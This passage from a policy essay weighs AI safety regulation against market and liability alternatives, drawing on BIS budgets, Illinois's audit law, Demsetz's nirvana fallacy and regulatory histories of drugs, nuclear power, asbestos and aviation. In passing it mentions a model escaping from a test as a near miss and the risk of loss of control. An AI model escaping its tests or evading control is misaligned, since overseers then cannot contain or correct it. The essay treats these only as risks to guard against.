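| 2025 | | $191 million enacted, of which the White House withheld $20 million |
| 2026 | $303 million | $235 million |
| 2027 | $450 million | $414.2 million in the Senate committee's bill |

The 2025 total is calculated from figures in Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025), and Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* gives the amount for 2026. If Congress approves the amount in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, BIS's budget will have more than doubled in two years. Ball's example therefore no longer proves that Congress won't fund a popular security task, though it shows that the money can come years late.

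The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, behaved much as Niskanen would expect. He called the 2026 request "the single largest investment in BIS history", according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and a year later asked for half as much again. Kessler (2026) told a House committee that the bureau was fulfilling its mission "more strongly than ever", but the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* described a less active bureau, with heavy staff turnover and slower decisions on licences. The bureau may still need the money. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a safety group with no salaries at stake in the bureau, urged Congress to grant the full $215 million increase for 2027.

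That group may not get quite what it lobbied for. The request would pay for 290 more enforcement agents, but according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, it would also make additional tariffs more likely, because the bureau investigates whether imports threaten national security. The bureau has long had this duty, so it could spend the money on it without a change in the law. The Commerce Department also stretched the bureau's export rules to cover Fable 5, so an agency can drift from its main job even when it is short of money for that job.

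The American AI centre is more clearly underfunded, with $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill to put the centre into law, called his own figure of $20 million a year "insufficient", proposed $100 million, and then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew the right amount (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The committee also kept a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

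Advocates can add that underfunding an agency now may make the ratchet worse later. If a disaster comes and no competent body exists, Congress will probably build one in a hurry, as it did with Homeland Security. Objectors can cite the same history to argue that a small agency gives a panicking legislature something to enlarge. I expect the advocates are right that underfunding is the more dangerous choice, since a panicking legislature rarely waits for a suitable agency to exist, but nobody has tested this.

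### Room to expand

Most safety agencies regulate a clearly bounded field. An aviation regulator may want more power, but it can only regulate things fairly closely related to aeroplanes. An agency for general-purpose AI has no such limit, because people use the same model to write homework, diagnose illnesses and look for flaws in software.

A safety agency's work could expand without any change in the law. Suppose a statute lets an agency investigate "serious harm involving an AI model". If AI plays a part in 2% of serious accidents, frauds and medical errors today and in 60% ten years from now, the number of cases the agency can investigate will grow thirtyfold, even if the total number of harms stays the same. This could happen without its staff asking for it, and they would find it hard to refuse the new cases, since each would fall within the words of the statute.

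Even a sceptic's list of sensible tasks can extend beyond safety. Ball's list of what frontier governance might include starts with checking training data for security flaws and ends with collecting information on how people use models, to study the economy and jobs. That research could be very useful, but it has little to do with catastrophe.

Governments can respond to new AI problems without giving them all to one agency. Britain's October 2026 package put £100 million into a separate biosecurity laboratory and £70 million into a centre for finding weaknesses in computer systems. This keeps the AI Security Institute's purpose narrower, but anyone who watched only the institute would miss most of the growth in the British government's work on AI.

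### How to measure mission creep

An agency's budget can grow without mission creep. To illustrate, we can compare three hypothetical agencies five years after each began with 100 staff, 90 of them working on catastrophic risks.

| Agency | Total staff | Staff on catastrophic risks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| B | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| C | 100 | 40 | 40% |

Agency A has grown without drifting from its original purpose, and if there are now four times as many frontier models to test, it has only kept up with its work. B and C have drifted by the same share, but B does more work on catastrophes than it used to, while C has dropped more than half of its original work. An objector who worries about state power should be most concerned about B, and a safety advocate about C.

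Who added the new work also matters. When Congress created a cybersecurity agency inside Homeland Security, elected members voted for it and voters could punish them. The fusion centres drifted into drug cases without such a vote. Ball objects to a central regulator largely because it would let officials settle disputes that belong to legislatures, so a fair count of added tasks should separate those a legislature assigned from those that officials or a president added by reinterpreting an old mandate.

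The Senate's review of the fusion centres is a good model for checking whether an AI regulator has kept to its purpose. An auditor could take everything the regulator produced in a year, including test reports, demands for documents and orders to companies, and count how many items dealt with a danger named in the founding law. Orders should weigh more than research papers, because only orders restrict anyone. The auditor would need to fix the categories in advance, because some items are hard to classify. For example, the AI Security Institute has published a large study of how AI models persuade people, which one reader might call preparation for a serious threat to democracy and another might call a first step towards policing speech.

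In Britain, an outsider could start on this now, at least for the work the institute publishes. In the United States, someone in Congress would first have to obtain the reports.

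## What is a fair comparison between markets and government?

An audit of an agency's failures can't show whether the public would be better off without the agency. Nearly 300 of the fusion centre reports had no connection with terrorism, but whether the centres were worth having depends on what the police would have done without them. The economist Harold Demsetz thought his profession often skipped this kind of comparison, and he described the mistake in *Information and Efficiency* (1969).

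### Arrow's missing comparison

Demsetz was criticizing another economist, Kenneth Arrow. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Arrow argued that private companies would invest too little in invention, partly because inventors can't insure themselves fully against failure. He concluded that the government, or some other body not run for profit, would have to pay for research. Demsetz replied that nobody could tell whether this would be an improvement "solely by examining the free enterprise solution". The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) compares Arrow to a skating judge who watches one of two contestants and then gives the prize to the other.

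Demsetz used the term "nirvana approach" for judging a real institution against an ideal one instead of against the real alternatives. Economists now usually call this the nirvana fallacy. He preferred a "comparative institution approach". According to the passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), an analyst may use an ideal as a yardstick, but has to measure every practical option against it and choose the one that falls least short. Suppose a perfect policy would save 100 lives a year, lawsuits would save 40 and a real agency would save 55. The agency is the better choice, even though it would save 45 fewer people than the perfect policy. If the agency would save only 30, lawsuits would be the better choice.

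He thought the nirvana approach made three errors more likely:

- The "grass is always greener" fallacy is to see that one arrangement works badly and assume that another would work better.
- The free lunch fallacy is to call a market inefficient because something is missing, without asking what it would cost to supply. Mines leave some iron ore in the ground because digging it up would cost too much, and nobody calls that a failure of mining.
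- The "people could be different" fallacy is to treat ordinary human behaviour as a defect of markets. Insured people take less care, so insurers refuse to cover some risks. Demsetz regarded this as a cost like any other, comparable to employees who slack off when nobody is watching. Officials have human weaknesses too. He thought politicians put off improving the postal service because they feared losing votes over the layoffs.

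Demsetz defended markets without claiming that they always do better. In a passage quoted in Farmer Hayek's *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015), he supported abolishing monopolies created by law because economists could predict fairly well how competition would work afterwards. They could not yet predict how the government bodies proposed to replace markets would behave. Public choice theorists have since tried to make such predictions, but theories like Niskanen's have a mixed record.

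### Both sides can make the mistake

Safety advocates commit the fallacy when they list the market failures in AI and assume that a competent regulator would correct them. Mentioning the regulator's weaknesses isn't enough to avoid it, because those weaknesses also have to change the estimate of how much good the regulator would do. Arrow discussed some problems with government funding at the end of his paper, but Demsetz complained that this didn't lead him to reconsider his verdict on the market.

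Critics make the same mistake when they list the Civil Aeronautics Board, environmental permits and understaffed AI offices as government failures, and then assume that competition, courts or insurance would work. Tabarrok is right to demand evidence that governments can improve companies' incentives, but anyone who would rely on the courts should have to show that real courts can improve them too, including when the damage exceeds everything the company owns. Each side may also assume that people will behave differently than they do. An advocate may say that an agency would work well if Congress funded it properly, and a critic may say that companies would be careful if their customers insisted on it.

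Economists may learn to look harder for market failure than for government failure. Farmer Hayek cites a study of 23 popular introductory textbooks that found, on average, more than five mentions of market failure for every mention of government failure. This ratio doesn't show which failure is more common.

### The comparison for an audit duty

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes this requirement on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From January 2028, they must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they do.

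An ideal auditor would understand frontier models, see everything, lose nothing by reporting bad news, and send the report to officials who would act on it. The real officials work for the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, and only the Attorney General can sue. The agency should have enough money, since developers have to cover the cost of administering the Act, but it may lack information. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the report before sending it, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company covered.

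New York City's experience with an earlier audit law is discouraging. Since July 2023, the city has required employers who use automated tools for hiring or promotion to get a yearly audit for race and gender bias and post the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Employers have a lot of discretion over whether the law covers them, so nobody could tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it. In December 2025, the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

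Illinois should find it easier to spot missing audits, because few companies build frontier models and the Act leaves them much less room to decide that it doesn't apply to them. Poor audits will be harder to spot. The Act forbids an auditor and a developer to have a financial interest in each other, and bans payment that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. An auditor with three clients who each pay $2 million would lose a third of its income if a harsh report drove one of them away. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes New York's law as the first attempt at an auditing regime for commercial machine learning, so there is little evidence of how such auditors behave.

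Without an audit law, some developers would still invite outsiders in, as Anthropic promised to do in September 2026, but a careless developer has the least reason to. Its customers might pay for checks that protect themselves, but they have little reason to pay for checks that protect strangers. A voluntary auditor would also want to keep its client, so the market has the same weakness as the Illinois system. But the market doesn't require developers to hire an auditor or publish the findings, so they could keep a bad report secret.

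The comparison should also include the law that would apply if Illinois had done nothing. California and New York already require very similar disclosures but no audit. Developers publish these disclosures on their websites, so people in Illinois can read them too. The only added benefit of the Illinois audit is therefore evidence that a company does what it says. A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would go further and have the federal government license and oversee the auditors. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system.

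| Option | Who checks the developer | Who checks the auditor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only (California, New York) | Anyone the developer invites | Nobody | A developer can publish a good plan and ignore it |
| Audit duty (Illinois) | An auditor the developer picks and pays | The public and the state, from a redacted report | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| Licensed auditors (federal draft) | A licensed body the developer hires | The federal government | The industry may capture the licensing office, and Congress hasn't passed the draft |

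The audits don't have to achieve much to justify their price. If ten developers each spent $5 million a year on them, the total would be $50 million, so preventing one $1 billion accident every twenty years would cover it. Counting only the money risks the free lunch fallacy, because the few experts who can audit a frontier developer could otherwise be doing safety research. Still, the Illinois duty is probably better than disclosure alone. It doesn't delay any products, and even a lenient auditor has to sign a report that describes any serious departures from the developer's plan. But the duty wouldn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model if its own plan allowed the release. Licensed auditors might be better still, and the Act leaves room for them, because a developer could comply by following a federal law with equivalent requirements, including audits.

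### By default or at the margin

Tabarrok's essay is about regulation by default, meaning the AI laws that governments tend to produce. Two commenters on *AI regulation is unsafe*, tlevin and Mjreard, thought this was the wrong comparison for someone deciding whether to campaign for a particular bill.

Suppose other groups will obtain AI laws that leave the public 10 points worse off than no law, and a narrow safety bill would recover 4 of those points. The public would still be 6 points worse off. Tabarrok would compare that with having no law and conclude that regulation had failed. Mjreard would compare it with the loss of 10 and call the campaign a success, like the German one for solar research. Mjreard saw safety advocates as an expert interest group competing with more selfish ones, so if they stayed out, the law would just lack their ideas. But Mjreard agreed with Tabarrok that advocates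 shouldn't support every AI bill in the hope that it will help.

Tabarrok worried that such campaigns spread fear, which helps other people pass bad laws. In the example, the campaign leaves the public worse off if those extra laws do more than 4 points of harm. His evidence, the 2023 Senate hearing, is mixed. News media and musicians would want royalties from AI companies even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Senator Blumenthal's suggestion that Altman's warning might have been about jobs is better evidence, because Blumenthal was using one fear to support another.

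The later state laws are more reassuring. According to DLA Piper, the California, New York and Illinois laws are very similar, and Illinois generally took the stricter version where the other two differed. The campaign led to tougher rules on the same subject rather than royalties for musicians. But any harm of the kind Tabarrok fears would appear in other bills, and it is hard to tell whether those bills' sponsors won votes because of safety advocates' warnings.

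AI laws would certainly exist without safety advocates. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and New York City's hiring law is about discrimination. Laws aimed at catastrophe would be much less likely, because Encode and its allies sponsored both California bills. Without them, the United States would probably have rules about hiring, copyright and professional licences, but few about biological weapons or loss of control. It would then bear many of the costs of regulation with little protection from the worst dangers.

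### Salib's complaint

Some critics say they would support the right kind of law. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2025) complained that people who want targeted laws against AI catastrophes keep opposing the actual bills. He named Kevin Frazier, who had criticised New York's RAISE Act, and Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who had criticised California's SB 1047. Salib is himself sceptical of most AI regulation.

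Frazier had objected that the penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, that the Attorney General had limited resources, that words such as "unreasonable" were vague, and that there might be too few auditors. Salib didn't think these criticisms were exactly wrong, but thought most would apply to any law. All laws contain some vague terms, for example, and all regulators have limited resources. Rejecting a real bill because it falls short of a perfect one is the kind of mistake Demsetz described.

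Salib thought rejecting a bill to wait for a better one made sense only if the critic could describe the better bill and had reason to expect Congress to offer it. Suppose the current bill is worth 4, a better one would be worth 10, and passing the first rules out the second. Waiting then makes sense only if the better bill has more than a 40% chance of passing. Salib put the chance of federal action any time soon close to zero, because the Trump administration opposed AI safety regulation. He also rejected the complaint that states would create a confusing patchwork, because a single state law can't be a patchwork, other states could copy it, and Congress could override state laws if they diverged too far.

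Events since June 2025 have mostly supported him. By December 2026 Congress still hadn't passed a law on frontier AI, while three states had passed similar laws with some differences. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident in California but 72 hours in New York and Illinois, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

Ball's record is a partial answer to Salib. He opposed SB 1047, the governor vetoed it, and a year later California passed SB 53, which Ball supported. In his view, rejecting the first bill led to a better law, though many safety advocates would say the new law is weaker. New York's bill also changed before it took effect. Salib described penalties of $10 million to $30 million, whereas the final law has maximums of $1 million and $3 million. Critics can therefore sometimes get a law they like better by holding out, but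 the law comes later. California went without a frontier safety law for that year, and whether this mattered depends on how soon the danger arrives.

### What each side has to show

An advocate of a bill that requires audits has to say who would enforce it, what those officials would see, and how a reluctant company would respond. The result has to be better than what would happen without the bill, including voluntary audits and other states' laws. Any bad laws that the campaign for the bill helps other groups pass count against it.

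Critics who would rely on courts or insurers should give an equally detailed account of them. If they object only to a bill's wording, they should propose better wording and explain why legislators would pass it. If, like Tabarrok, they object to safety campaigns in general, they need evidence that the side effects usually outweigh the benefits. Bad laws that would have passed without the campaigns are not evidence against them.

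When neither side has the evidence, both tend to put the burden of proof on the other. Demsetz's argument gives little support to either. He called Arrow's charge that the market was inefficient "premature" because Arrow had not shown that a real alternative would do better. A claim that regulation is unsafe is also premature if nobody has examined what would replace it. We can get some idea of what to expect from regulators and markets by looking at how often each has failed in other dangerous industries, and the Illinois audits will add a little evidence from 2028.

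## How often have regulation and markets failed in other dangerous industries?

Critics of AI regulation often cite medicines and nuclear power, where they think excessive caution has killed people. Safety advocates prefer to cite cleaner air, unleaded petrol, the ozone treaty and air travel.

### Winston's survey

*Government Failure versus Market Failure* (Winston 2006), by an economist at the Brookings Institution, is the broadest survey of the American record. Winston collected published research on policies meant to correct market failures, from antitrust law to pollution control, and concluded that government failure cost the United States hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and perhaps considerably more than market failure did.

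Several safety agencies did badly. Federal workplace inspections prevented only about 2 to 3% of injuries. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had no measurable effect on accidents at home, and the mine safety agency cost more than twice what it was worth. Superfund, the programme for cleaning up toxic waste, spent 95% of its money on projects that removed 0.5% of the cancer risk. Workers' compensation did much better, because employers with more accidents pay more for insurance. Without it, deaths at work might be as much as a third higher. Government deserves some of the credit, since the law makes employers buy the insurance.

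The annual losses with dollar figures in Winston's summary table total $66 billion to $82 billion, but they have little to do with safety. Badly priced roads, airports and public transport account for $51 billion, and farm supports and trade barriers for the rest. For most safety rules, the table records only that they raise costs.

Winston also counted a policy whose benefits exceeded its costs as a failure if a better-designed one would have done much more good for the money. His alternative was often a tax on the harm. If Congress would never have passed the tax, he was comparing a real rule with an ideal one, the mistake that Demsetz described. He accepted that externalities such as pollution had caused serious problems that justified government action. An AI catastrophe would be an externality too, so his survey is a better argument for choosing cheap and effective rules than for having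 none.

Winston named the credit rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's among the private bodies that warn buyers about risk, but they now look like a poor example. In 2006, the year his book appeared, Moody's gave its top rating to thousands of mortgage securities, and it later downgraded 83% of them, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis.

Clifford Winston has since put more emphasis on the long run. In the introduction to his latest book, quoted in Econbrowser's *Clifford Winston* (2025), he argues that markets can correct their own failures over time, while governments rarely reform bad policies. A reader of the blog called it wishful thinking to expect competition to repair a market in which competition has already failed.

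### The medicines that never arrived

Around 1960 a sedative called thalidomide caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. American law already required evidence that a new medicine was safe, and Congress responded in 1962 by also requiring companies to prove that it worked before they could sell it.

Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of the 1962 drug law is the classic case against cautious regulators. He used the years before 1962 to predict how many new medicines would have appeared without the law. He then compared what patients gained from having fewer useless drugs with what they lost when useful ones never reached the market, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reports that he found the law had halved the number of new drugs each year and doubled the cost of developing one, without making ineffective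 drugs any rarer. He put the net cost in preventable sickness and death at $300 million to $400 million a year.

Critics soon noticed that the number of new drugs also fell in foreign countries, which had not passed the American law. *New Drug Approval*, an article from the Cato Institute, acknowledges this. Economists later compared the United States with Britain and found that drug research had become less productive in Britain too, though the decline was smaller. The law therefore probably explains only part of the American decline.

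The evidence on delay is stronger. By the late 1960s, patients abroad were getting new drugs months or years before Americans did. Winston reports that in the 1970s and 1980s these delays were equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10% on drug purchases, and thinks they undoubtedly caused thousands of deaths. But he says nobody had measured how many lives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) saved by keeping harmful drugs off the market, so the net effect on lives is unknown. More recently, *Peltzman Revisited* found that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

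Peltzman's study is about proving that a drug works, whereas AI safety bills are about proving that a model is not dangerous. Thalidomide was a success for American safety review, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept it off the market under the pre-1962 law. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes two FDA critics who make a similar point, that the 1962 law would have done little or nothing to prevent the tragedy that inspired it.

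### Approving the harmful and blocking the useful

A regulator can err by approving something harmful or by blocking something useful. Suppose a new medicine would save *B* lives in its first year if it is safe, but has a probability *h* of a hidden defect that would kill *D* people before anyone noticed. Another year of tests would reveal the defect. On average, waiting prevents *h* × *D* deaths and allows (1 − *h*) × *B*. If *h* is 5%, *D* is 10,000 and *B* is 1,000, waiting prevents 500 deaths and allows 950, so the regulator should approve the medicine now.

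An official may still prefer to wait. If she approves the medicine and it turns out to be defective, journalists can interview the victims' families and Congress can ask who signed the approval. If she waits, about 950 people die of a disease they already had, and nobody can tell which of them the medicine would have saved.

The FDA seems to have reacted this way after Vioxx, a painkiller it approved in 1999. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, and an FDA scientist and his colleagues estimated it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Winston noted that medicines approved in the first half of 2005 had taken almost twice as long to approve as those approved a year earlier, though the mix of drugs may have been different.

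People waiting for a medicine can also make themselves visible. AIDS activists did so, and in 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. The agency approved 259 new drugs from 1993 to 2000, compared with 170 in the previous eight years.

An AI regulator might not be as cautious as the FDA. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, customers noticed immediately, and AI companies have far more money for lobbying than AIDS patients had. A dangerous model that officials allowed might harm nobody for years. Officials could therefore get into more trouble for blocking a useful model than for allowing a dangerous one, at least until the first disaster.

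### Nuclear power and its replacements

Coal kills about 25 people for every terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power kills about 0.03, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy*. The nuclear figure includes deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A rule that prevents a nuclear accident can still cause deaths if it leads people to burn more coal.

*Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke) reports that the number of official regulatory guides for American nuclear power rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and that some of them applied to plants already under construction. In most industries costs fall with experience, but *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American plants and found that the cost of building a plant more than doubled each time the industry's total capacity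 doubled.

Regulation was only part of the cause. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. According to a 1988 government cost database, these expenses rose partly because of new safety rules, but also because of rework, late designs and low morale. Even the Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of regulation from those of bad management, and that nobody knows whether the rules were worth their cost. Analysts still disagree, and The Regulatory Review's *Why U.S. Nuclear Licensing Moves So Slowly* (2026) lists cheap natural gas, expensive finance and the politics of nuclear waste among the rival explanations.

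The extra scrutiny may have made reactors safer. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, found that reactors whose operating licences took 1% longer to obtain later reported about 0.4% fewer safety incidents. For reactors affected by a 1971 court ruling on environmental studies, the average review lengthened from 21 months to 46. If Benson's estimate holds for such a large increase, those reactors would have had roughly 27% fewer incidents. These were minor incidents, not meltdowns, and Benson warns that the data can't prove that longer reviews prevented them.

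The largest estimates of harm concern nuclear plants that were never built. Construction in democracies almost stopped after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, estimate that the resulting air pollution has caused the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, 141 million of them in the United States. Their paper is preliminary, and they advise against taking the number literally because they could not calculate the benefit of having fewer reactors that might melt down. They also found that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement and that such reactors have more accidents, so fear of nuclear accidents may have made some accidents more likely.

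Fossil fuel interests, as well as safety regulators, held back nuclear power. After Chernobyl, American fossil fuel companies gave more money to congressional candidates, and members who received it became more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by the miners' unions began to speak against it more often. This looks much more like Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists than anything AI companies have done so far. The Soviet state had designed, built and run the Chernobyl reactor, so the accident was a government failure.

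Estimates of this kind can change a lot. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) calculated that Germany's decision to close reactors after Fukushima was costing about $12 billion a year. Most of that came from deaths due to air pollution, about 1,100 a year according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. In the version that Jarvis and colleagues published in 2022, the cost was between €3 billion and €8 billion. They still thought policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to consider the closures worthwhile.

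Poberejsky and Gex (2024) went much further in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, arguing that if the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had not happened, nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million early deaths. In their scenario, American reactors become about three times as powerful and make up 94% of the country's generating capacity. But they acknowledge that 40% of the cancelled reactors were cancelled before the accident, and Benson dates the surge in regulation to about 1970.

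For AI, the equivalent of coal is whatever people would use if strict rules kept them from using the best models. They might use older models, which are probably safer, or capable models from less careful developers.

### Clean air, lead, ozone and flying

Winston thought that American air pollution rules had produced only small net benefits, because large gains in health came at a high cost to industry. In 2011, by contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act would prevent about 230,000 early deaths in 2020 alone, and bring $2 trillion in benefits for $65 billion in costs. Winston had left out most government studies because he considered them prone to bias.

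The EPA had an interest in the result. Its figure depends heavily on how many deaths it attributes to fine particles, and it assumed that no state would have tightened its own rules without the amendments. But even if the agency overstated the benefits thirtyfold, they would still exceed the costs. Independent research supports part of the EPA's account. The economists Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker found in 2018 that pollution from American factories fell by 60% between 1990 and 2008, mostly because of environmental regulation. Winston's complaint about cost also has merit. When the government let power companies trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide, they cut their emissions for 25 to 34% less than under the older rules.

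Removing lead from petrol was a clearer success. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, and the EPA estimated that the benefits were at least three times the costs. Tradable permits saved refiners hundreds of millions of dollars. But the danger was known long before the EPA acted. Workers died making the additive in 1924, and a government committee decided in 1926 that it had no good grounds for a ban. Companies then sold leaded petrol for half a century, which makes it an example of both market failure and a regulator approving something harmful.

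The ozone treaty has eliminated about 99% of the chemicals it controls, and United Nations scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040. The treaty also survived some cheating. After 2012, monitoring stations detected new emissions of a banned CFC, which researchers traced largely to eastern China, and the emissions fell again after the discovery became public. Monitoring the atmosphere would not reveal an illegal AI training run.

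Flying has become very safe. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that a passenger's risk of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 flights between 1968 and 1977 to 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Regulators helped bring this about, as did better engines, flight simulators and airlines' wish not to frighten their customers. Investigators publish the causes of crashes, and since 1976 American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them.

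Regulation and the market both failed to prevent two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. After the first crash, the agency estimated that the flaw behind it could cause about 15 more over the life of the fleet if it wasn't corrected, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, but the threat of such losses didn't prevent them.

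### What liability did about asbestos

Johns-Manville was the largest American producer of asbestos, a mineral that builders and shipyards used for insulation. The industry had evidence by the 1930s that asbestos dust scarred workers' lungs. In 1949 the company's medical officer advised against telling workers that their X-rays showed early damage. Asbestos diseases usually take decades to appear, and an American appeals court first held manufacturers liable to an insulation worker in 1973.

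The asbestos company Johns-Manville went bankrupt in 1982. A trust took over its debts to victims, and by 2001 it could pay only 5% of the value of each claim. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, counted 730,000 claimants against all asbestos companies by 2002. The companies and their insurers had spent $70 billion on the claims, and claimants received 42% of it.

Liability failed mainly because it came so late. If investors require a 7% annual return, a $1 billion bill that is sure to come due in forty years reduces a company's value today by only about $67 million, and the executives who caused it will have retired by then. Concealment further weakened the incentive to prevent harm, because a company's reputation doesn't suffer until people find out.

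The US government was also slow to act on asbestos. It set its first national workplace limit in 1971, and a court overturned most of the EPA's ban in 1991. American use of asbestos peaked in 1973, when both the new limit and the lawsuits were beginning to have an effect, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the decline.

Broughel expects companies to fix their own problems faster than governments would, because their money and reputation are at stake. In 2023 he praised several efforts, including OpenAI's promise to devote 20% of its computing power to research on keeping very advanced AI under control. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for that research.

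### Statutes, agencies or lives

The failure rate depends on what one counts. Of four of the EPA programmes Winston assessed, he found that the clean air rules produced small gains and the lead permits large savings, while the clean water rules and Superfund cost more than they were worth. Half of these four failed, but a different selection would give a different rate. Counting by agency leaves only one case, the EPA, and requires a judgement about whether it succeeded overall. Someone who counts lives will care mostly about clean air, because the EPA's estimate of 230,000 deaths prevented in a year is far larger than anything in the other three. The White House budget office has found the same pattern across the government, with a few clean air rules providing most of the estimated benefits of all major regulations.

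Counting lives doesn't necessarily favour regulation. If each person who dies early loses ten years of life, clean air rules save Americans about 2.3 million years of life annually. Makarin and colleagues' figure for the nuclear slowdown in the United States works out at about 4 million years of life lost annually. On these very rough numbers, the slowdown's toll exceeds the benefit of clean air rules, regulation's greatest success, although regulators caused only part of the slowdown.

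People also choose which cases to cite. Broughel warns advocates that a few isolated examples don't justify a regulation, and a few isolated failures don't justify rejecting regulation either. tlevin's list of successful regulations, in the comments on *AI regulation is unsafe*, included the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on company accounts, but Winston cites a legal scholar who thought its rules on corporate governance were ill conceived. Winston searched more systematically and said he looked for successes as well as failures. But he could only find what economists had chosen to study, and a rule that prevents accidents may attract less research than one that causes a scandal.

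### Which industries resemble AI?

Frontier AI has few producers, changes quickly and could harm people who never used it, and its worst disaster might leave nobody alive to learn from it. None of the older industries has all four features, and none changes as fast as AI.

| Industry | Producers | Who bears the harm | Learning from early disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Many | Mostly patients | Usually possible, since companies can withdraw a drug |
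| Nuclear power | Few | Neighbours, sometimes whole countries | Possible, at great cost |
| Airliners | Few | Mostly passengers | Possible after every crash |
| Leaded petrol | Few | Everyone nearby, especially children | Slow, because the damage was hard to see |
| CFCs | Few | People worldwide | The ozone hole gave a warning in time |
| Asbestos | Few large ones | Mostly workers | Very slow, because the diseases take decades |

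CFCs are probably the closest match to AI, since a few companies making them endangered the whole world. But nobody can measure how close an AI model is to causing a catastrophe as reliably as scientists measured the ozone layer, and no safe substitute does everything the model does.

Aviation is the most attractive example for an AI safety agency to follow, but it is also one of the industries least similar to AI. Flying became safe through decades of crashes that killed hundreds of people at a time, after which investigators could study the wreckage. AI regulators could copy aviation's confidential reporting of near misses, such as a model escaping from a test, but they can't rely on learning from the worst accidents, which might leave no one able to investigate.

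Nobody can state a general failure rate for regulation or markets, because that would require a complete list of cases, an agreed measure of success, and a good estimate of what would have happened otherwise in each case. Even a reliable average would be a weak guide to AI. Regulation worked best when officials could measure the harm and companies could reduce it fairly cheaply, as with lead and CFCs. Markets worked best when customers or workers could see the danger and demand a lower price or a higher wage. A catastrophic risk from AI meets neither condition at present, so supporters of either approach should expect it to do worse than it did in its best cases.

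## Do extreme stakes justify regulation that may fail?

Someone who expects an AI catastrophe can accept that regulation has a patchy record and still want to try it. Daniel Kokotajlo made this point in the comments on *AI regulation is unsafe*, comparing regulation to surgery on a dying patient.

Whether to operate depends on the odds, and a few symbols help to set them out:

- *p*, as before, is the chance of a catastrophe without the rule.
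- *a* is the chance that the rule works, in which case it cuts that risk by a fraction *r*.
- *b* is the chance that the rule backfires, in which case it raises the risk by a fraction *s*.
- *c* is the rule's ordinary cost, such as delayed medicines, as a share of everything at stake.

Otherwise the rule changes nothing. Its net gain, also as a share of what is at stake, is

*p*(*ar* − *bs*) − *c*

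Suppose *p* is 10%, and a rule has a 30% chance of cutting the risk by a fifth and a 20% chance of raising it by a fifth. Then *ar* is 0.06 and *bs* is 0.04, so the gain before costs is 0.2 percentage points. With eight billion lives at stake, the rule saves 16 million lives in expectation. If the two chances are swapped, the expected loss is 16 million lives.

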